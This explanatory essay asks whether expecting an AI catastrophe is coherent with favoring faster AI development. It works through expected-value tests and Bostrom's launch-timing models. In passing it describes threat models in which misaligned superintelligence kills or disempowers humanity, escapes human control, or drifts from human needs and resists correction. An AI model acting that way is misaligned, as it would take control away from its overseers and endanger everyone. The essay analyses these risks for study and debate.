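# Can one coherently expect an AI catastrophe and still favor racing toward advanced AI?

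## What the combined view claims and what would make it inconsistent

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Some of them also want companies to develop it quickly, or help companies do so. These two attitudes look contradictory to many outsiders. Whether they are depends on what these people expect, what they favor, and what they believe would happen if development went more slowly.

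An exchange in September 2026 brought the puzzle to wide attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned and left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a research leader at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making far more capable systems safe. He stayed in the industry despite holding these views.

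### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many researchers think it could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successors.

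Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the fear concerns an unaligned superintelligence. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke writes that such a system might end humanity deliberately, because people stand in the way of its goal, or incidentally, as people pave over an anthill to build a road.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The combined view pairs a high p(doom) with a preference for faster AI development.

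Expected value is a way to compare choices with uncertain results. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10, although it will probably win nothing.

### What people mean by catastrophe

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 20% may have different events in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls "doom" a catch-all for dangers ranging from engineered diseases to AI systems that escape human control. Unlike extinction, disempowerment might leave people alive, perhaps comfortably so, but no longer able to decide what happens to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a related danger, loss of control, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on its likelihood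 varies greatly.

Whether p(doom) is a reason to slow down or speed up can depend on which outcome counts as doom. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, a user called lumpenspace defined doom as a silent universe without any intelligence in it, and thought this less likely with AGI than without. Anyone who defines doom this way can argue that AGI protects against it, whatever happens to humans.

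An estimate must also specify the period it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a company developing advanced AI, converts a 1% monthly hazard into a probability of about 11% over a year. If the same hazard continued for ten years, the probability would be about 70%.

Not everyone who fears a catastrophe expects one in the ordinary sense of thinking it more likely than not. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, which is roughly the threshold for expecting it. Both figures are high by the standards of daily life. As Axios observes, almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

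Some statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned, expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Working out his p(doom) would also require knowing how likely he thinks developers are to do that.

### What people mean by racing

In the plainest sense, favoring racing means wanting the whole world to reach AGI sooner, which is different from wanting one's own country or company to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racer as an actor driven mainly by the goal of speeding up its own AI development to reach AGI before others. Such an actor also has a reason to slow its competitors, so its supporters could welcome the world reaching AGI later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that it is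 morally right. The moral claim also requires believing that this nation's victory would be much better for the world. In an essay that Semafor summarized in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Working at an AI developer doesn't prove that someone has either wish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement of AI capabilities while his company went on building AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states. Hubinger, in his remarks about extinction, likewise gave a high estimate of the risk but didn't call for faster development.

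Opposition to a pause is weaker evidence still. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too limited to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He judged both cases by what researchers could do with the time, which changed with the technology. Other opponents of a pause may doubt that anyone could enforce it.

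### When the two attitudes conflict

A forecast and a preference cannot contradict each other directly. An ice hockey coach whose team is one goal down in the last minute will often replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The coach expects to lose, and makes the change because losing is more likely without it. To turn a high p(doom) and a wish for speed into a contradiction, a critic has to add premises:

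- Faster development makes catastrophe more likely than some slower course would.
- The slower course is open, and the person's support makes some difference to which course the world takes.
- Survival after fast development is not so much better than survival after slow development that it makes up for the added risk.
- The person ranks the two courses by expected value, or more cautiously than that, and wants to follow the ranking.

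It is inconsistent to accept all of these and still favor speed, but someone who rejects even one may be consistent, whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 90%.

None of the premises is trivial. In Gan's model, for instance, delay reduces danger only through the safety research that developers complete in the meantime. The slower schedule itself adds to the total hazard because it keeps risky systems in use for more months.

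Anthropic defends its own position by challenging the premise that an alternative is open. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character the company wants for its Claude models, denies that it is contradictory for Anthropic to develop a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This defense depends heavily on the condition that powerful AI is coming regardless, so a person who thinks that governments could slow all developers together would need a different one.

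Coherence requires only that a person's beliefs, values and preferences be consistent with one another. Someone who believes on poor evidence that speed makes AI safer can coherently want speed and still be badly wrong. A coherent choice may also be impermissible. For example, a fund manager who stakes clients' savings on a long shot without asking them may be acting consistently with his own beliefs and preferences.

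Good faith is also a separate matter from consistency, since sincere people often hold inconsistent attitudes. Axios reported that many observers took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or for "fear marketing" ahead of a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon had rejected that reading in his resignation post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes. He wrote that executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than they do in private. He is only one witness, but he was leaving the industry when he wrote this. Goedecke, who is inclined to doubt the apocalyptic scenarios, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger, was publishing papers about it by 2008, long before there was an AI boom to promote. That history makes marketing a poor explanation of the belief in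 general, though it doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

### A test of consistency

Suppose a person compares a fast course of development with a slow one. Let pF and pS be the probabilities of doom on the fast and slow courses, with doom meaning, say, human extinction this century. Let VF and VS be the value of the future on each course if humanity survives, and let doom have a value of zero. The chance of survival on the fast course is 1 − pF, so its expected value is (1 − pF)VF. A person who goes by expected value therefore prefers the fast course if

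(1 − pF)VF > (1 − pS)VS.

Rearranging gives the condition that VF, the value of surviving at speed, must exceed VS, the value of surviving at the slower pace, by a proportion greater than (pF − pS) / (1 − pF). This is the risk that speed adds, divided by the chance of surviving at speed. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Doom if fast | Doom if slow | Required excess of VF over VS, doom worth zero | Required excess if doom is as bad as slow survival is good |
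|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 95% | 94% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

If racing raises p(doom) from 40% to 50%, it must make survival at least 20% more valuable to justify the risk. The same 20% applies to a rise from 94% to 95%, because in both cases the slow course makes survival 1.2 times as likely (60% against 50%, and 6% against 5%). For a rise from 9% to 10%, survival would have to be only about 1% more valuable. An extra point of risk therefore takes more benefit to justify when doom is already likely. The benefits of speed reach only those who survive, and at a p(doom) of 95% the chance of survival is one in twenty, while the extra point of risk removes a sixth of the survival chance that the slow course offered.

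If speed doesn't affect the risk (pF = pS), any advantage of VF over VS is enough to favor racing, whether p(doom) is 5% or 95%.

Logan Riggs, another commenter under Katja Grace's essay, roughly estimated how much would be lost by waiting a year. About 1% of the world's population dies each year, so for someone who counts only people now alive, the delay forfeits about 1% of what an early success would bring. He concluded that the delay is worth it only if it lowers p(doom) by one percentage point. This approximation works near his own estimate of 10% but fails for pessimists. By the inequality, the break-even reduction is 1% of the chance of survival on the slow course, which is 0.9 percentage points if pS is 10%, 0.5 if it is 50%, and 0.06 if it is 94%.

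The two courses differ much more in risk in Gan's calibrated scenario. The risk of an irreversible loss of control is 75% at full speed and 8% under a policy that puts safety research first. If that loss counts as doom, fast survival would have to be worth about 3.7 times as much as slow survival to justify full speed. The slow policy reduces the value of AI services to customers by 13% over five years, so if only those services mattered, VF would be about 1.15 times VS. But the slow policy supplies no services in the first two years, so VS would be zero for a person who looked no further ahead, and that person would choose full speed. Gan does not convert risk and services into a common measure. His scenario also rests on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

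People who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they value different outcomes. The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for "effective accelerationism", a movement for faster technological progress) estimates that a pause would halve the chance of human extinction, from 10% to 5%. It also estimates that a pause would raise expected deaths from 3.2 billion to 3.4 billion, because more people would die while waiting for AGI. On these estimates, someone who wants to minimize expected deaths should oppose the pause, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term future should support it.

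Zero may also be the wrong value for doom. It suits a quick extinction if one counts only the good that is lost. A future of lasting misery under AI control would have a value below zero, so each added point of risk would lower the expected value by more. If doom is as bad as slow survival is good, the required excess doubles, as the last column of the table shows. Someone who sees value in AI systems that outlive humanity would instead put doom above zero and require a smaller excess. If speed doesn't change the probability of doom, the value assigned to doom doesn't affect the choice.

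People who work in the field disagree about whether values or forecasts do more to divide them. Adam Kaufman, replying to Grace, argued that two people can understand the situation equally well and choose differently: one would gladly take even odds of death or aligned superintelligence, while another would refuse a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. A commenter named Knight Lee answered that supporters of speed mostly have a low p(doom), or expect worse if a rival country wins, so that the quarrel is largely about facts. Both kinds of difference can make the combined view coherent:

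- Aligned superintelligence might greatly extend human life, and people who would die waiting for it gain a great deal if it comes early. This raises VF relative to VS. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the gamble to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.
- A person may hold a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here mostly those already alive. Many of them could die during a long delay. On an impersonal view, by contrast, good lives that have not yet begun also add value, and a few years' delay takes almost nothing from so long a future.
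- A person may believe that speed lowers the risk, so that pF is smaller than pS.
- A person may think that advanced AI will arrive on much the same schedule whatever he or she does, or that the final outcome does not depend on anyone's choices.

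## How much risk of death a longer life could justify

A person can favor speed despite a high p(doom) if success would be worth far more than the life people can otherwise expect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk that gain could justify, counting only people who are already alive.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while people who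 never build superintelligence will still die. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and Bostrom counts these deaths as part of the harm of not having superintelligence.

The heart patient, however, has only months to lose and would sensibly accept a dangerous operation. Most people alive today have decades to lose, so whether they should accept one depends more on how much life it would add.

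### The now-or-never model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has 40 more years to live, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If that chance never changes, life expectancy is one divided by it, or about 1,400 years.

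Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is better than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the previous section's consistency test, with never launching as the slow course. People who survive a launch can expect 35 times as many years of life as they would without one, so a launch can be very dangerous and still raise life expectancy.

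The same reasoning works for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m0 and m1 be the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life without superintelligence is worth q0/m0 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), meaning years weighted by how good they are. A successful launch is worth q1/m1. Launching is better if (1 − x)(q1/m1) > q0/m0, which rearranges to

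x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the resulting thresholds for the 1,400-year case and for a case in which success adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging itself proves hard to treat.

| Quality of life after success | Highest risk if people then live 1,400 years | Highest risk if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
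| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Under this rule, even a modest medical benefit would justify a one-in-three risk if a higher life expectancy were all that mattered. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% would need success to add only about four and a half years to the 40. At 50%, success would have to double the 40 years, and at 90% it would have to raise the total to 400.

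The average also covers people with very different numbers of years left. If success gives everyone 20 more years, a person with 10 years left gains life expectancy from a launch at any risk of death below 67%, while a person with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to have more reason than the young to want an early launch.

The x in these formulas is the chance of human extinction. Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher probability of a misaligned superintelligence, plausibly up to 100%, since such a system might not kill everyone. This follows only if the survivors also get the long lives, and a misaligned system might spare people without improving their health.

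Bostrom's working paper calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits better, because the result depends on assumptions about medicine that nobody can yet check.

### Risk aversion over a lifespan

The 97% threshold treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Few people choose that way. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, and that many might refuse even if heads also added an extra year. People who refuse are risk-averse, meaning they prefer the safer option even though the gamble offers the same number of years on average, or slightly more.

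A simple way to represent it is to value L further years of life at L^(1−γ) instead of L. The number γ (gamma) measures how risk-averse the person is. At γ = 0 every year counts equally, and as γ rises toward 1, each additional year adds less. Immediate death has a value of zero. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

| γ | Highest risk of immediate death worth taking to double one's remaining life | Highest risk for 1,400 years instead of 40 | Highest risk for 60 years instead of 40 |
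|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 33% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 93% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 30% | 4% |

The γ of 0.26 is the middle of three values (0.15, 0.26 and 0.35) that Bostrom takes from health economics research. Readers can use the second column to check these values against their own preferences. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling their remaining years. Anyone unwilling to take that risk has a higher γ. Someone who would accept at most a 7% chance has a γ of about 0.9, and should refuse a launch with a p(doom) of 50% even if success were sure to bring 1,400 years of life. No study has observed people choosing among lifespans that long, so applying any value of γ here is an extrapolation.

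The calculation simplifies by treating both lifespans as certain. Under a constant hazard, some of the long lives would end early and others would last several thousand years. If the long life varies in this way and the 40 years stay fixed, the thresholds for γ = 0.26 and γ = 0.9 fall only slightly, to about 92% and 26%. The formula also cannot represent extreme caution, because with γ at 1 or above, immediate death becomes infinitely bad and no benefit could justify even the risk of crossing a road.

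Impatience can lower the threshold more than moderate risk aversion does. Suppose a person cares 3% less about a year of life for every year they must wait for it. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years of life today, because most of them are far off, and the 40 years are worth about 18. The threshold drops from 97% to 44%, or to 72% if life after superintelligence would be twice as good. Bostrom's results are consistent with the 44% figure. With a 3% discount, no improvement in quality and no prospect of making the system safer, he finds that launching immediately is best at a 20% risk and never launching is best at 50%.

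Some people would go further and say that a life is more or less complete at seventy, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. If they are right, extra centuries add little, and better lives within the normal span would have to justify the gamble. Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it isn't much evidence about whether someone's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much to them as their fortieth.

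### What economists' planners would accept

Economists have studied a related gamble in which the main benefit is faster economic growth. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone. The most important curvature in their models is the one for consumption, the goods and services people use. This section calls it θ (theta) to distinguish it from γ. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become.

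In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long such a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

A simple version of the problem shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. If the planner looks only at the standard of living reached when the AI stops, another year of growth is worth its risk until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At θ = 1 the planner stops after 40 years, having accepted a total risk of 33% for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At θ = 2 the value of extra consumption falls faster, so the planner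 stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4% and consumption up by 57%.

Jones also lets AI lower mortality, which greatly increases the total risk the planner tolerates. The ceiling on consumption does not limit the value of longer life. Suppose AI did nothing for growth but halved the mortality hazard from 1% to 0.5%, and the planner discounted the future by 1% a year. The discounted value of a life would rise from 50 years to about 67. The planner would then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, whatever the value of θ, because the potential loss and gain are both measured in years of life.

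The planner in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025) is usually far more cautious. Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk the planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They assume that growth becomes explosive only after an AI takeover, meaning that AI makes society's main decisions. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by between 5% and 40% a year after a takeover by aligned AI. Misaligned AI kills everyone immediately, and extinction has a value of zero. The table shows their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Its last column covers a different trade-off, in which growth accelerates but humanity is certain to die out later.

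| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner think values of θ above 1 are the most realistic, and they conclude that the planner would probably not develop such AI unless it were almost completely safe. They also advise caution about the numbers, because economists estimate θ from ordinary choices about money, and nobody knows whether it describes how people feel about extinction.

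The steep fall between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 depends heavily on how well off the model assumes people already are. The published thresholds imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life has no value in the model. When θ is 1.5, that much consumption already provides 99.5% of the well-being that unlimited consumption could. A planner who believes this has almost nothing to gain from growth and so refuses almost any risk. Someone who thinks billions of people now live far below the best possible life would not accept this assumption.

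Ordinary deaths make an even larger difference. Growiec and Prettner agree that including lower mortality would always make the gamble more attractive, but they treat it as a reduction in the risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids or nuclear war. That risk is already small, and they note that AI might increase it. Bostrom's argument concerns individuals, who die at a high rate even if humanity survives.

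One can add those deaths to their model by having the planner count only people now alive and giving them Bostrom's two mortality hazards. At θ = 1.5, the tolerated risk then rises from 0.28% to about 44%. This matches the discounted threshold for a longer life without any economic gain, because extra consumption hardly matters at that θ. The exact figure is uncertain, since the 3% discount may already partly account for people's own deaths. Still, most of the difference between the two papers' results comes from whether individuals' deaths count as a harm of going without AI. Once those deaths count, the planner's caution about money matters much less.

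Binder (2021) had earlier described a similar split between individuals and humanity in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

A person who prefers a dangerous launch of transformative AI to none at all can consistently want enormous spending on safety. At θ = 1, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than go without transformative AI. The same planner would give up 87.5% of each year's consumption, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

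### Whether success would bring the extra years

All the high thresholds assume that aligned superintelligence would rejuvenate people. Bostrom expects it to speed up biology and medicine so much that cures for all diseases become realistic, and in his model mortality falls as soon as it is launched. But when he discusses AI slightly short of AGI, he says new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the whole world.

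Some delay of this kind would lower the average only slightly. If the treatments arrived 20 years after a launch, and people kept dying at the old rate until then, the threshold would be 95% instead of 97%. But many of today's old people, who have the most reason to hurry, would die before the treatments came.

Unequal access matters more. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold 77%. If one in a hundred received it, the threshold would be 25%. These thresholds are averages across everyone, and for people who knew they would be left out, the threshold would be zero. The threshold would also be 77% if everyone received the treatment but it had only a 10% chance of working. Adding strong risk aversion (γ = 0.9) to that 10% chance lowers the highest acceptable risk to 4%, which removes most of the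 case for launching.

The long lives also require the world to stay safe for many centuries after the launch. Growiec and Prettner consider AI that is well aligned at first but later departs from what people need and resists correction. Suppose this danger and others, such as war, together had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Life expectancy after a successful launch would then be about 93 years instead of 1,400, and the threshold would be 57%.

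Survival might also be worse than the life people have now. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, the user cousin_it argues that AI could obey a few powerful people and let them dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter replied that servitude would lose its economic purpose once machines did everything better. That removes one motive for it, though people also seek power because they enjoy having it. The now-or-never model doesn't account for this outcome, and anyone who takes it seriously has to lower the value they assign to success.

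The thresholds also assume that superintelligence is the only route to a very long life. Oliver Habryka objected that this assumption settles the answer in advance if one also assumes that humanity should gamble without limit on immortality for people now alive. Another critic asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance of biotechnology extending lives within the next few decades.

Such a chance would lower the threshold in the now-or-never model. If r is the probability that a person now alive would reach the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, the threshold becomes 97% × (1 − r). A 10% chance lowers it to 87%, and a 50% chance to 49%. Someone who simply adds up years and has modest hopes for medicine therefore still has a high threshold. Those hopes matter more to a person whose threshold is already close to their p(doom).

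Bostrom models a world in which mortality falls without superintelligence, and finds that this justifies longer delays. He doesn't put a probability on that world. In the comments he agrees that better longevity medicine, or better cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later), would be a good reason to wait longer for AI. He thinks current preservation methods have a reasonable chance of working, but hardly anyone uses them, and progress against aging has been slow.

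People may also want things that a count of years leaves out. Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the paper that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. He added that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives might lead people with children to want a later launch and people with aging parents to want an earlier one. He accepted that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis. In his view, the patient would still make the final decision, informed by calculations of this kind.

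### Certain death for 97%, or a 97% chance for all

Bostrom notes in the paper's footnote 21 that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One critic built an objection on this. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. It would kill nearly 8 billion people. Yet everyone's life expectancy, calculated before anyone knows who will survive, would rise from 40 years to 42. By the now-or-never rule, this outcome is therefore exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years.

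The critic expects almost everyone to find the massacre in the first deal monstrous. But the gamble on extinction seems worse, at least to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild. It is hard to see how someone could reject the massacre and accept the gamble. Risk aversion about one's own life doesn't change this, since each person has the same 3% chance of a long life either way.

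Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% as an acceptable level of risk. The simple model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and his later models also account for factors such as risk aversion and the chance to make AI safer by waiting. The critic answered that the objection applies to those models too, with 97% replaced by whatever risk remains at launch. The critic seems right, because lowering the risk makes both deals less terrible but doesn't explain why only one should be acceptable.

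Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. Many moral views make this distinction. But it is a better defense for bystanders than for developers, because a company that launches a system it thinks may kill everyone is doing more than letting progress continue.

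His other answer was about equality. Choosing the victims at random gives everyone the same chance, but it leaves a few people with fourteen centuries of life and the rest with nothing, and some egalitarians object to unequal results as well as unequal chances. But the alternative achieves equality mostly by killing everyone, so anyone who prefers it for this reason would have to think that a catastrophe is worse if a few people survive.

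Growiec and Prettner offer a reason to rank the two deals as the critic does. New births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so humanity may reasonably be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own lives. A defender of the gamble who still rejects the massacre must appeal to something other than life expectancy, such as a rule against deliberate killing. Anyone who accepts such rules must then ask whether they also forbid risking other people's lives without their consent.

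## Whether to launch at once or wait for safer systems

Someone can prefer a dangerous superintelligence to none and still want to go slowly. The 97% threshold and its variants compare launching now with never launching, and leave out launching later. A heart patient who accepts that he needs bypass surgery may still put it off for a year if a more skillful surgeon will soon join the hospital. He has to weigh how much safer the operation will become against the chance of dying while he waits. Similarly, a person who favors speed because it would save lives must believe that a delay would lose more life than it would save.

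### The timing model

Bostrom turns this trade-off into a formula. He keeps the two mortality hazards of the now-or-never model: m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch, and m1 = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful one. The launch also carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and each year of safety research removes a fixed fraction g of whatever risk remains. If launching today would carry a risk of p0, launching after t years carries a risk of

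p(t) = p0·e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

Here r is g converted into a continuous rate. If g is 10%, r is about 0.105, and a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

The average number of years people can expect, if the launch takes place at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p(t))/m1.

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. A longer wait improves the odds of success but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. The best compromise is to launch at

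t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

The same result is easier to follow as a stopping rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The threshold does not depend on the starting risk p0. If p0 is higher, people wait longer but accept the same risk when they launch.

The rule comes from asking whether one more year of waiting is worthwhile. Research during that year lowers the risk by about r·p, and the survivors gain a year of life, worth m1 = 1/1,400 of a very long life. But a fraction m0 of the population dies during the year, and each of those people had a 1 − p chance of such a long life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when r·p = m0(1 − p) − m1, which rearranges to the threshold above.

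With g at 10%, the threshold is about 18.6%. At that level of risk, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but deaths during the year would cancel out the benefit. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.4 years to fall to the threshold, and waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about 8 months, which adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120.

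| Risk removed each year (g) | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the published table has 14.3 years. A commenter on Bostrom's paper who reran the model found the error, and the formula does give 31.4.)

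Without safety progress, r is zero and the rule becomes 1 − m1/m0, the 97% threshold again. Waiting then gains nothing, so the only choice is whether to launch at all. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the safety work is soon done. The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

The mathematician Haggstrom, a critic of the paper, points out that it sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's tables this happens only when safety research achieves nothing and people value distant years as much as near ones. If research removes even 0.1% of the risk each year, the best choice when starting from a 95% risk is to wait about 17 years.

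Waiting too long also does less harm than it may seem. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, any delay shorter than about 28 years gives people a higher life expectancy than launching immediately. A supporter of speed who accepts these numbers could fairly object to a 40-year delay but not to a 15-year one.

### What the actual death rate does to the result

The model's death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but places many deaths too early. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of a population of 8.2 billion. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the present rate.

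Bostrom does not test how much this matters, so the calculations below are not his. With m0 at 0.75% and g still at 10%, the launch threshold falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The wait grows from 9.4 years to 20 if the starting risk is 50%, and from 8 months to more than 11 years if it is 20%.

This check overcorrects because it leaves out aging. The world's death rate stays low partly because new people keep being born, but the model counts only people already alive. As they age, a larger share of them will die each year. Suppose their death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by about 3.8% a year, which again gives them an average of 40 more years of life. The stopping rule still applies, with the death rate at the time in place of m0, so the acceptable risk rises as people age.

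| Death rate before launch | Wait from 20%, and risk at launch | Wait from 50%, and risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | 8 months, 18.6% | 9.4 years, 18.6% |
| Constant 0.75% | 11.4 years, 6% | 20 years, 6% |
| 0.75%, rising with age | 8.4 years, 8% | 15 years, 10% |

The third row is the most realistic, although it still treats the population as one group and leaves out the chance that a war or pandemic will kill many people during the wait. This row makes a long delay reasonable in cases where the original model favors launching almost at once.

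The present death rate matters most for people who want to launch immediately, because whether to wait at all depends on how many people will die in the near future. Rearranging the stopping rule gives the rate of safety progress below which an immediate launch is best.

| Risk of launching now | Highest g at which launching now is best, with a 2.5% death rate | The same, with a present death rate of 0.75% |
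|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 9% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

This condition is hard for the combined view to meet. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% who wants superintelligence now, in order to live longer, has to believe that a year of research would lower the risk by less than about a third of a percentage point. Someone at 90% has to believe that research is practically useless. Some pessimists believe this, and for them the position is coherent. But many people who put the risk that high also think more time would help, so they cannot use this argument for an immediate launch. Nobody has measured g, so both groups rely on judgment.

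Rerunning the model every year would not delay the launch forever. The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also worried that if the best delay is three years today, it would still be three years next year. But by then the risk will have fallen, so the remaining wait will be shorter. Even if planners always counted everyone alive at the time, including new babies, they would launch when the risk fell to about 6%.

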